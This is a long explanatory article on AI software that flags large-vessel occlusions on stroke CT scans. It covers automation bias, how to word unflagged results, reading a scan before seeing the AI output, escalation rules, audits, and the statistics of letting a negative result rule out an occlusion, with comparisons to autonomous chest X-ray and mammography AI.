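A separate status for scans that the software could not analyse may have a side effect. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, 259 clinicians read cases of patients who were struggling to breathe and chose treatments for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. For one group, the AI replaced all of its wrong predictions, and a few correct ones, with a message that it deferred to the clinician.

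On those decisions, the clinicians failed to give a needed treatment 42% of the time, compared with 31% when they worked without AI. Clinicians who saw the wrong predictions missed treatments about as often (41%). Everyone who would see the message had first confirmed that it gave no opinion about the patient. Some may still have taken it for a "no", or the predictions that remained visible may have drawn their attention to other conditions. Among clinicians who had used decision-support software before, the rate of missed treatments rose by only 2 percentage points. Familiarity may therefore help, but more of these clinicians were physicians, which could also explain the smaller increase.

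A stroke app that reports "no bleed" above "LVO: not analysed" would present a similar mixture. The second line should therefore include an instruction to read the scan as if the hospital had no software. It should also arrive as a notification, because somebody has to act on it. At the failure rates Kunst and colleagues found, a hospital scanning 500 patients a year would get 15 to 55 of these notifications annually.

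### Stating the error rate

Scaringi and colleagues recommended telling radiologists how many false alerts to expect at their own hospital. For a negative result, the equivalent figure is the local false omission rate, the share of unflagged scans that contain an occlusion. Researchers at Brown University have tested how stating this rate affects mock jurors, but no experiment on radiologists seems to have been published.

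In a study described by AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, 1,334 people acted as jurors in a patient's lawsuit against a radiologist over a missed brain bleed or cancer. When the AI had also missed the bleed, half of the jurors sided with the patient, but only a third did if they knew that 1% of the AI's negative results were wrong, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Michael Bernstein, who worked on the research, suggests that people who aren't told the error rate imagine AI to be more accurate than it is.

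Radiologists who worry less about lawsuits may find it easier to overrule the software. But the experiment doesn't show that stating an error rate makes anyone look harder. It could make them look less carefully, because a doctor who reads that only 1% of negatives are wrong has good reason to relax. The students in Skitka's study underestimated how accurate their aid was, so telling them the true figure would have increased their trust.

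The average also understates the risk for patients with severe symptoms, the cases that matter most, because their risk is much higher to begin with. A small hospital can't measure its own rate precisely either. With 500 CTAs a year and the performance that Karamchandani and colleagues measured, it would expect about six missed occlusions, and a count of six is compatible with a true rate from 0.5% to 2.8%.

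A better figure to display is the number of occlusions the software missed out of all those it should have found. It makes the software's weakness plain, and it doesn't shrink just because most scanned patients have no occlusion.

### A sample message

Suppose that a product checks only M1. When it analyses a scan and flags nothing, the app could show this in plain grey text:

A notice for an unflagged scan could read: "The LVO software analysed this CTA at 14:07 and did not flag it. It checked only the left and right M1, not the internal carotids, M2, basilar or any other artery. This result does not rule out an M1 occlusion, as the software missed 9 of 41 at this hospital last year. No clinician has recorded a reading of this CTA. Severe symptoms warrant an immediate call to the on-call neuroradiologist."

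The opening line shows that the software received and analysed the scan. It leaves out "normal" and "no LVO detected" because they look like findings. The text is grey because a green label would be reassuring. The doctor can use the time to check that the result belongs to the latest scan.

The second line is meant to keep doctors from taking "not flagged" to cover the whole brain. For Viz LVO, it would list the end of the internal carotid as checked, since Innolitics (2022) includes it in the product's coverage.

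The warning in the third line already appears in the FDA's 2022 letter. A summary for another Brainomix triage product, reproduced by Innolitics, also states that a scan without a notification "should not be viewed as indicating that LVO is excluded". A doctor on a night shift is unlikely to have either document open. The invented figure of 9 in 41 matches the miss rate that Karamchandani and colleagues measured, and a hospital would replace it with its own figure.

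The fourth line is for cases where the emergency doctor, the radiologist and the thrombectomy specialist each assume that another has looked. It is the most expensive part because the app has to exchange data with the hospital's reporting system. The last line gives the doctor something to do.

Many doctors reading five lines on a phone will stop after the first, so that line has to be safe by itself. Nobody has tested this wording, but a hospital could do so by showing its stroke doctors several versions and asking what they would do next for the same patient.

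### Warnings and practice

One objection to warnings is that people get used to them and ignore them. In Skitka's study, telling students about omission errors did not significantly reduce those errors, and the clinicians who confirmed that a deferral was not a judgment either way still undertreated patients.

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) gives stronger evidence by comparing a warning alone with a warning plus practice. In the study, 23 engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft's life-support system with an automatic aid that announced faults and suggested repairs. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and that they should check it. During training, about half of the students also worked with an aid that missed two of ten faults, and the experimenter told them how many they had caught.

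In the test, the aid correctly reported nine faults and missed the tenth. 80% of the students who had only heard the warning overlooked that fault, compared with 18% of those who had practised with misses. The gap is very large, although the groups were tiny (the percentages fit 8 of 10 students and 2 of 11).

When the aid missed another fault later in the test, only 22% of the students who had only heard the warning overlooked it. They had apparently learned from an earlier miss what they had not learned from the warning. A stroke doctor may take a long time to learn the same thing. At the rate in Karamchandani and colleagues' network, a doctor who sees 100 suspected strokes a year would encounter about one missed carotid or M1 occlusion in that time, and might never hear that the software had missed it.

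A hospital could show clinicians what its own software misses by collecting CTAs on which it missed a clot and mixing them with ordinary scans. Clinicians would read each scan with the software's output beside it, then learn straight away whether there was a clot. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, a statement from five radiology societies, also recommends teaching from local cases and sorting the software's failures into types.

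However, practice did not protect the students from wrong advice. About three-quarters of them carried out a repair that the aid had wrongly suggested, with no difference between the groups. Training should therefore include false "no LVO detected" messages as well as missing alerts. The students who had practised also checked the system about a third more often while the aid raised no alert, and in a hospital that extra checking would take time from other patients. They took the test soon after training, so the experiment did not measure how long the benefit lasts.

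Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This is compatible with the spacecraft experiment, which Manzey also worked on, if practice reduces one kind of mistake without preventing the bias altogether. Some of the trained students in that experiment still overlooked the fault.

Wording is still worth improving because it can correct a false belief, such as the idea that the software checks the basilar artery. It is much less likely to keep a busy doctor vigilant, so a hospital also needs safeguards that change what people do.

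### Reading the scan before seeing the output

One such safeguard is to hide the software's output until a clinician has recorded a first reading, so that it can't influence that reading. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this on 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings on each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's flags from the start, and eight recorded their own answers first. Final answers agreed with the AI on 91% of findings among those who saw the flags from the start and 89% among those who read first. Reading first did not make the radiologists significantly slower.

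The effect was clearest where the AI had raised a flag. Where it had not, radiologists reported a finding in 7% of cases if they saw the AI's output immediately and 8% if they read the images first, a difference that could be chance. But the experiment could hardly have detected whether reading first helps radiologists catch findings the AI misses. Based on the published error rates, the AI missed about 16 findings in the roughly 1,175 cases it left unflagged. Even if one group had found all 16 and the other none, their rates would have differed by only 1.4 percentage points.

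Reading first also helps only if people then stick to a correct answer. The veterinary radiologists usually kept their answers, revising about 5% of those on which they disagreed with the AI. But in the mammography study that AuntMinnieEurope describes, radiologists abandoned a correct first answer for altered advice almost as often as they followed it when they saw it first.

In stroke, hiding all the software's results until someone has read the scan would also delay the alerts. Suppose the software flags 88 of 100 patients with an LVO. In the FDA's ContaCT summary, alerts came 51 minutes before the radiologist's call, and in the pooled trials each hour of delay lowered the share of successfully treated patients who later lived independently by about five percentage points. Losing those 51 minutes would therefore mean that about four fewer of the 88 patients lived independently. Reading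 the scan first would have to preserve independence for as many of the 12 patients whose clots the software missed, which would be difficult. If alerts speed up treatment by only 11 minutes, as in Houston, the loss falls to about one patient in the 88, and waiting might be worthwhile.

A hospital can avoid most of this trade-off by sending alerts immediately, so that patients with an alert lose no time, and showing "not flagged" only after the clinician has recorded a reading. Clinicians who are unsure ask an expert regardless of the software's result.

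The protection is incomplete because doctors who know how quickly alerts usually arrive can guess the result. In the tests of Brainomix 360 Triage LVO, notifications took between 86 and 178 seconds. The failure message also can't be delayed until the scan has been read, so if neither an alert nor a failure message has arrived after five minutes, the scan was probably not flagged. Even so, a doctor may give less weight to a guess than to a written negative.

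Clinicians may resist having to enter their own assessment before seeing the AI's. Bach and colleagues showed six ophthalmologists a prototype that worked this way. Three expected it to improve accuracy but slow them down, and the other three did not think their diagnoses could get more accurate. Bernstein told AJMC that reading twice takes longer but should reduce a radiologist's legal liability for a missed abnormality. He said researchers still needed to study whether reading twice improves diagnosis.

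### When the patient and the software disagree

Sometimes the symptoms point strongly to a blocked artery and no alert comes. A hospital can decide in advance what happens then, so that the patient's care doesn't depend on how much one doctor trusts the software. The rule might read:

1. If a patient has severe symptoms and no alert has come five minutes after the CTA, a neuroradiologist or stroke specialist reads the whole scan immediately.
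2. If the software did not analyse the scan, the team proceeds as if the hospital had no software.
3. If the examination or a perfusion scan suggests a blocked artery, that finding overrides the software. A normal perfusion scan does not cancel the expert reading.
4. Treatment that does not depend on the CTA goes ahead.

The Brainomix summary on Innolitics similarly advises that patients get angiography or other standard care for their symptoms "irrespective of the output".

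The rule takes expert time, but the amount is reasonable for patients with a high enough chance of an LVO. If symptoms put that chance at 30%, about one in eleven patients without an alert has an LVO. At ten minutes a scan, a specialist would spend just under two hours to find each missed clot. If the chance were 1%, finding each one would take about 440 readings, or 73 hours.

The hospital therefore has to decide what counts as severe. A strict definition saves time but excludes some patients with a basilar occlusion, which can begin with dizziness. The rule could include them by also listing warning signs of a stroke at the back of the brain, such as sudden double vision, that count regardless of overall severity.

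Suppose the rule is applied to the 70-year-old woman with the limp right arm and lost speech, in a hospital with the M1-only product. Her CTA finishes at 14:03. No alert has come by 14:08, and her symptoms count as severe, so the emergency doctor phones the neuroradiologist. The doctor asks whether the left carotid or middle cerebral artery is blocked, because a request reading "?seizure" would lead the radiologist to expect open arteries. The plain CT shows no bleeding and nothing else rules out the clot-dissolving drug, so she gets it without waiting for the radiologist's answer.

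At 14:12 a perfusion scan shows slow blood flow across much of the left side of her brain. The neuroradiologist finds the left M1 open, as the software did, because blood is crossing from the other side. But an open M1 explains neither the slow flow nor the symptoms, so the neuroradiologist traces the blood supply back towards the neck. The contrast fades and stops just below where the left internal carotid divides. The software does not check that artery. The thrombectomy specialist gets a call at 14:20, about two and a half hours after the patient's first symptoms.

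If the neuroradiologist had found nothing, a second expert would have read the scan, because her symptoms would still have been unexplained. Without the rule, her CTA would have gone into the ordinary queue, where unflagged scans waited an average of 49 minutes in Thompson and colleagues' example. A hurried reader might then have missed the clot, as first readers often did in the Swedish series of occlusions at this site.

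Staff can forget a rule as easily as a warning, so the hospital's computer system should apply the rule where possible. If the scan request records severe symptoms and nobody has entered a reading after ten minutes, the system could page the neuroradiologist.

### Checking the software against final reports

A monthly audit would provide the local figure for the message and the missed scans for training. The hospital would list every patient with an LVO and check whether the software had flagged the scan, left it unflagged or failed to analyse it. It would count clots outside the product's coverage separately, and record when a clinician first opened each scan and when somebody recognised the clot.

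*The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* reports such a comparison in 959 patients with injuries. The software detected 57 fractures that radiologists had missed, and the radiologists detected 37 that the software had missed. The paper's percentages imply that the software and the radiologists never missed the same fracture. That is hard to believe with 567 fractures, and it suggests that the researchers had no way to find fractures that both had missed.

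The measure in the five societies' statement has a different gap, because it leaves out every occlusion that the software missed. A hospital that used only this measure would learn nothing about false reassurance. The measure counts the flagged scans whose reports omit the abnormality and divides that count by the number of reports that include it, which estimates how many more occlusions radiologists could find by following alerts.

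Final reports can also hide delays. *Assess AI Ingest Specification Designed Document v3* (Bialecki, 2024) describes how hospitals can send AI results and radiology reports to the American College of Radiology for comparison. The system accepts only final reports. If a resident misses a clot at night and a consultant adds it before finalising the report the next morning, the final report is correct, although the patient may have lost the chance of thrombectomy. The audit therefore also needs the resident's first reading and its time.

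Clots that both the software and the radiologist missed are the hardest to count. Re-reading a random sample of scans would find them slowly, because a rough estimate from the Swedish accuracy study puts them in only about one analysed scan in 250. A hospital would find them faster by starting with patients whose CTA report mentioned no occlusion but whose later scans showed a large stroke.

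## What it takes for a negative to stand on its own

No LVO detector seems to be authorised in the United States to rule out an occlusion, and no company seems to have publicly asked for that authorisation. To qualify, a product would have to miss almost no occlusions in a large test on ordinary patients, with its threshold set for ruling out occlusions rather than for raising alerts. In breast screening, a European certificate has allowed one program since September 2026 to report clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them. Screening differs from stroke care, though, because few of the women screened have cancer and doctors don't have to find a missed cancer within hours.

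### What a maker would have to supply

A diagnostic negative for LVO would need:

- a scope that names the arteries the software checks and the patients it suits
- a threshold chosen for exclusion, so low that almost no occlusion falls below it
- an "uncertain" output for scans that are neither suspicious enough for an alert nor clear enough to exclude
- proof of accuracy in the patients whose scans the software would exclude
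- a named person or organisation that answers for the misses.

Current arrangements don't settle the last of these. The FDA (2025) clearance for Brainomix 360 Triage Stroke, which looks for LVOs on plain CT, makes "notified clinicians" responsible for reviewing the full images. There are no notified clinicians when the software sends no alert, but this matters little as long as a radiologist reads every scan anyway. If a negative result ended the reading, the manufacturer, the hospital or a particular doctor would have to accept responsibility beforehand.

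A narrow scope also limits how much work a negative result can save. Even if the software could exclude an M1 clot with certainty, a radiologist would still have to check the CTA for clots elsewhere, narrowed neck arteries and aneurysms.

### Why one threshold cannot do both jobs

If the software gives each scan a suspicion score, the threshold for alerts has to be fairly high, because specialists who get too many false alerts start to ignore them. Ruling out an occlusion requires a separate, very low threshold, because it's possible that nobody will look at the scans below it.

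In a hypothetical set of 1,000 scans, 100 show an occlusion. The alert threshold has the average sensitivity (87%) and specificity (95%) of the products in Susanti and colleagues' meta-analysis. The figures for the lower threshold are invented. One of the 100 scans with an occlusion scores below it, as do 40% of the 900 scans without an occlusion.

| Output | Occlusion | No occlusion | Total | Share with an occlusion |
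|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 87 | 45 | 132 | 66% |
| Uncertain | 12 | 495 | 507 | 2.4% |
| Excluded | 1 | 360 | 361 | 0.3% |

If the hospital used only the alert threshold and treated every scan below it as clear, it would miss 13 occlusions. If it used only the lower threshold and sent an alert for every scan above it, specialists would get 639 alerts, 540 of them false. With both thresholds, 12 of those 13 occlusions fall in the uncertain group of 507 scans, which radiologists can read next.

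The drawback is that half of the patients get no firm answer from the software. A hospital that bought it to save time might be tempted to raise the lower threshold.

Real products may exclude fewer than 361 scans. When Ha and colleagues set two detectors to catch 91% of occlusions, specificity fell to about 80%, and catching 99% would lower it much further. If clots behind good collaterals score as low as open arteries, no threshold can separate the two.

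The 0.3% is also an average. In this example the negative likelihood ratio is 0.01 ÷ 0.40, or 0.025. A patient with a 30% chance of an LVO based on her symptoms would still have about a 1 in 94 chance after the software excluded it, assuming it works equally well in patients like her. That may be too high to leave her scan unread, so the maker might have to restrict exclusion to patients with a low initial risk.

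### How many scans it takes to prove it

If the software's true miss rate is *m*, the chance that it catches *n* occlusions in a row is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. If it catches all *n*, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is the value of *m* that makes this chance 5%, or roughly 3 ÷ *n*. With no misses in 300 occlusions, the upper bound is about 1%.

If 10% of patients have an LVO, it takes about 3,000 consecutive scans to collect 300 cases. At the 5.7% that Karamchandani and colleagues found, it takes about 5,300. The maker could reach 300 faster by selecting scans with known occlusions, but the test would then be less representative of the mixture of patients and faulty scans that a hospital sees.

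By comparison, the ContaCT test included roughly 150 occlusions. Even if the software had caught every one, the upper confidence bound on its miss rate would have been 2%. It missed about 18, which put the upper bound at almost 19%. That was acceptable for software that only sends alerts, but far too high to exclude an LVO.

A maker would be unwise to plan for exactly 300 occlusions. Software with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the 1% target, would have only a 22% chance of catching all 300. To allow for one miss and still show a miss rate below 1%, the study needs about 475.

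The calculation also treats all occlusions alike. Software could catch 300 carotid and M1 clots but be useless for the basilar artery, which accounted for 4% of the occlusions in the Stockholm series. Collecting 300 basilar occlusions from consecutive patients would take about 75,000 scans. A maker would probably exclude that artery from the software's scope or gather basilar cases separately from many hospitals.

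### How to judge software that removes scans

Four FDA scientists and a university colleague have examined how to assess programs that take scans out of the radiologist's queue. Researchers usually test these programs on old scans that radiologists have already read. They remove the scans the software marks as negative and measure how the results change.

Fan, Thompson and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices*, point out that such a simulation is bound to give an ambiguous answer. Removing scans can only lose correct detections and false alarms, so sensitivity can't rise and specificity can't fall. To weigh the loss against the gain, they calculate

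score = sensitivity − [(1 − *p*) ÷ (*p* × *U*)] × false positive rate,

where *p* is the share of people with the disease. *U* is how many times more it matters to get the answer right for a person with the disease than for one without it. For American breast screening they set *U* at 162, an estimate that one of them, Craig Abbey, had helped to derive in earlier work from how radiologists trade the two errors against each other.

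They applied this to an American set of 26,540 mammograms. Without the software, sensitivity was 90.6% and the score was 0.850. When the software removed 30% of the scans, sensitivity fell to 88.0% and the score to 0.835, a drop that could be due to chance. When it removed half, sensitivity was 82.7% and the score was clearly worse.

In a Norwegian set, removing 70% of the scans lowered the cancer detection rate from 0.61% to 0.53%, a loss of about one in eight of the cancers that radiologists had found. Fan and colleagues describe the drop as relatively small compared with the work saved, and it is small as a share of everyone screened.

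The method would need changes before anyone could use it for stroke. Nobody seems to have estimated *U* for a missed LVO, and the formula omits the radiologist time saved, which would be the main benefit of excluding CTAs. The simulations also assume, much as the ContaCT reviewers did, that radiologists read the remaining scans exactly as before. Fan and colleagues expect readers to adjust, because disease is more common among the scans that are left. In screening, though, the change would be slight. In an editorial quoted by Hall (2025) in *Mammography Study*, Jeremy Wolfe calculates that removing half of the mammograms would raise the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.4% to 0.8%.

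### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

ChestLink, a program from Oxipit, reports chest X-rays by itself when it is highly confident that they are normal. It leaves the rest to radiologists, so it already has something like an "uncertain" output.

The fullest test is *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, in which Plesner, Müller and colleagues ran the software on X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals and compared its results with the judgement of three chest radiologists. The software caught 1,090 of 1,100 abnormal X-rays (99.1%) and 616 of 617 with critical findings. The original radiology reports had caught 72% and 94%, respectively.

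The software achieved this by clearing only 28% of the normal X-rays, or 7.8% of all X-rays. Oxipit expects the program to automate more, between 15% and 40% of daily reporting, and begins each installation by checking the customer's old X-rays to see how many the program could clear.

The Danish counts also show why high sensitivity isn't enough. The software cleared 130 X-rays, but ten of them, or one in 13, were abnormal, including one with a critical finding. The proportion is that high because 72% of the patients had an abnormal X-ray. RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays* suggests that the program would do especially well in outpatient settings, where more of the X-rays are normal.

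Results from other populations fit that. *Using artificial intelligence to detect chest X-rays with no significant findings* (2022) tested the software on primary care patients in Oulu, Finland. The software could clear 36.4% of the normal X-rays and missed no critical findings. In a much larger British evaluation, described in AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*, it cleared 9,821 X-rays that clinicians also considered normal. It also cleared 426 that clinicians had reported as abnormal. Fifteen of those disagreements were clinically significant, about 0.15% of the X-rays it cleared.

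The share of X-rays that software can clear depends heavily on the threshold. In *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues looked for thresholds that would exclude disease without increasing diagnostic errors. According to RSNA, Plesner concluded that AI could report more than half of normal chest X-rays with fewer clinically relevant errors than current practice, but wanted a prospective test before widespread use. These studies all compared software with human readings, and none appears to have followed patients whose X-rays nobody had read.

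### Mammograms with fewer readers, or none

The best trial of using a negative AI result to reduce human reading is MASAI, in Sweden's breast screening programme. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram there. In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The radiologists also used the software to help find cancers.

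The main outcome was interval cancer, meaning a cancer that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of a woman's last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results from 105,934 randomised women. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 with standard double reading, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the AI strategy passed narrowly, with an upper limit of 18%. Sensitivity was higher with AI (80.5% against 73.8%) and specificity was the same.

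AusDoc's headline overstates the result, because the confidence interval includes the possibility of no reduction. The trial still shows convincingly that most women can safely do without a second reader when AI supports the first. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a 44% reduction in reading work.

But a radiologist still read every mammogram. MASAI therefore supports using a low score only to drop a second reading, which doesn't exist at a hospital where one radiologist reports each CTA.

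In September 2026, the German company Vara announced European certification for a program that can report clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist. At least one radiologist still reads all other mammograms, and national guidelines determine whether a screening programme may use the software this way. Constantin (2026) reports in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* that the certificate does not cover women with symptoms or diagnostic work, and that the company's best-known study, which included 461,818 women, tested a different way of using the software.

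Vara attributes the certificate largely to its monitoring system. It says the system tracks each site's cancer detection rate, recall rate and equipment changes, and returns the site to full human reading if they go outside set limits. Such monitoring would be harder to copy for stroke. Vara's customers screen more than 250,000 women a month, while a hospital that scans 500 suspected strokes a year might see 50 occlusions. If its software's miss rate rose from 1% to 5%, the hospital would go from missing one occlusion every two years to missing two or three a year, and could take a long time to notice.

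American regulators have not gone as far. Software in the triage class leaves every scan in the queue, so a product that removed scans would need a different route to market. Aidoc (2026) announced in June that the FDA had given its First Read software a "breakthrough" designation, which is meant to speed up development and review but does not permit sale. First Read drafts chest X-ray reports, which a clinician has to approve. A draft that describes a normal chest is also a negative, and Aidoc lists automation bias among the known risks of such software.

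### Why stroke is harder than screening

Software that is safe enough for screening can be too risky for an emergency department. With the negative likelihood ratio of 0.025 from the two-threshold example, a negative result would lower a screened woman's chance of cancer from 0.4% to about one in 10,000. The same result would lower the stroke patient's chance of a large-vessel occlusion from 30% to one in 94.

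A missed LVO also leaves less time to correct the error than a missed cancer does. A missed cancer can do great harm, but the woman may notice a lump, and she has another mammogram in a year or two. A patient with a missed LVO may lose the chance of thrombectomy that same day. Finally, screening programmes invite people who are mostly well, while stroke patients come in because something is wrong. If software excludes an LVO in a patient who cannot speak, doctors still have to find the cause.

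### When a negative could stop the scan itself

Software that looks for LVOs on plain CT raises a different danger. Plain CT comes before CTA, so a negative result may lead a doctor to cancel the CTA that would show the clot. When software misses a clot on a CTA, a radiologist can still find it on the images, but if the CTA is cancelled, there are no images of the arteries to check.

*AI Decision Support for Emergency Triage of Large Vessel Occlusion* pooled ten studies of 3,632 patients, published between 2020 and 2026. The software detected 78% of LVOs in the front of the brain, with a specificity of 88%. On the same kind of scan, expert readers detected 62% and other readers 60%, with similar specificity. If 20% of patients have an LVO, the software would leave 752 of every 1,000 patients unflagged, and 44 of those 752 would have an LVO. A hospital that skipped the CTA after a negative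 result would miss one LVO for every 17 scans it skipped.

Rai, Al Halak and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Detection of Large Vessel Occlusions on NCCT*, report a more reassuring negative predictive value of 95% for Brainomix's software. But about half of their 612 patients had an LVO. In the counts that the meta-analysis took from this study, the software did not flag 385 patients, and 100 of them had an LVO, which gives a negative predictive value of 74%. The published 95% fits a population in which about 13% have an LVO, so the researchers presumably adjusted it to resemble ordinary practice. The adjustment is reasonable, but even at 95%, one in 20 unflagged patients has an LVO.

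Rai and colleagues also gave the software each patient's stroke severity score. Specificity rose from 93% to 99%, while sensitivity stayed about the same (65% against 67%). Adding the score made alerts more reliable but left negatives about as reliable as before.

The makers do not claim that their products can exclude an LVO. The FDA clearance for Brainomix 360 Triage Stroke states that the software is not a "rule-out device" and does not replace angiography. In the company's test, the software missed 34 of 112 LVOs. Innolitics reproduces similar wording for a Methinks product that also covers M2. It also reports that the March 2026 clearance for Annalise's software, which looks for signs of a recent stroke, states that the results are not for ruling out findings.

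### Hospitals without night cover

The case for letting a negative software result rule out an LVO is strongest where CTA is unavailable. Some hospitals can't perform one at night because no trained technologist is there. A doctor must then decide from the examination and the plain CT whether to transfer the patient, and a decision not to transfer in effect rules out an LVO. In the meta-analysis, non-expert readers missed 79 of 200 LVOs on plain CT, while the software missed 44. It seems perverse to forbid using software that misses fewer LVOs if the doctor is going to decide from that scan anyway.

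Too few people are also available to read scans. Aidoc, which sells software to relieve this shortage, cites research that the time to interpret American outpatient scans more than doubled between 2014 and 2023. In the two-threshold example, excluding 361 CTAs for each missed occlusion would free about 60 hours of radiologists' time, at ten minutes a scan. Radiologists could use some of those hours to read the flagged and uncertain scans sooner, which might help more patients than the one harmed by the missed occlusion.

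These arguments depend on figures that nobody has established. The studies of plain CT were all retrospective, and about half of the patients in a typical one had an LVO. The meta-analysis found only low-certainty evidence that software is more sensitive than readers, and none of the studies measured how doctors responded to a negative. A small hospital would also do better to let an alert speed up a transfer, and ignore the software when it raises none, than to trust either the software or a human reader. Patients with severe symptoms should have a CTA with or without an alert.

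A hospital could test exclusion on CTAs while radiologists still read every scan. The software would mark the scans it would have excluded, radiologists would read all the scans without seeing the marks, and an independent panel would check every disagreement. The Danish researchers proposed a similar step for chest X-rays, with radiologists still reviewing each one the software had reported. For LVO, if the software missed none of the occlusions it is meant to find, about 3,000 consecutive scans might be enough to show that its miss rate for those occlusions is below 1%.
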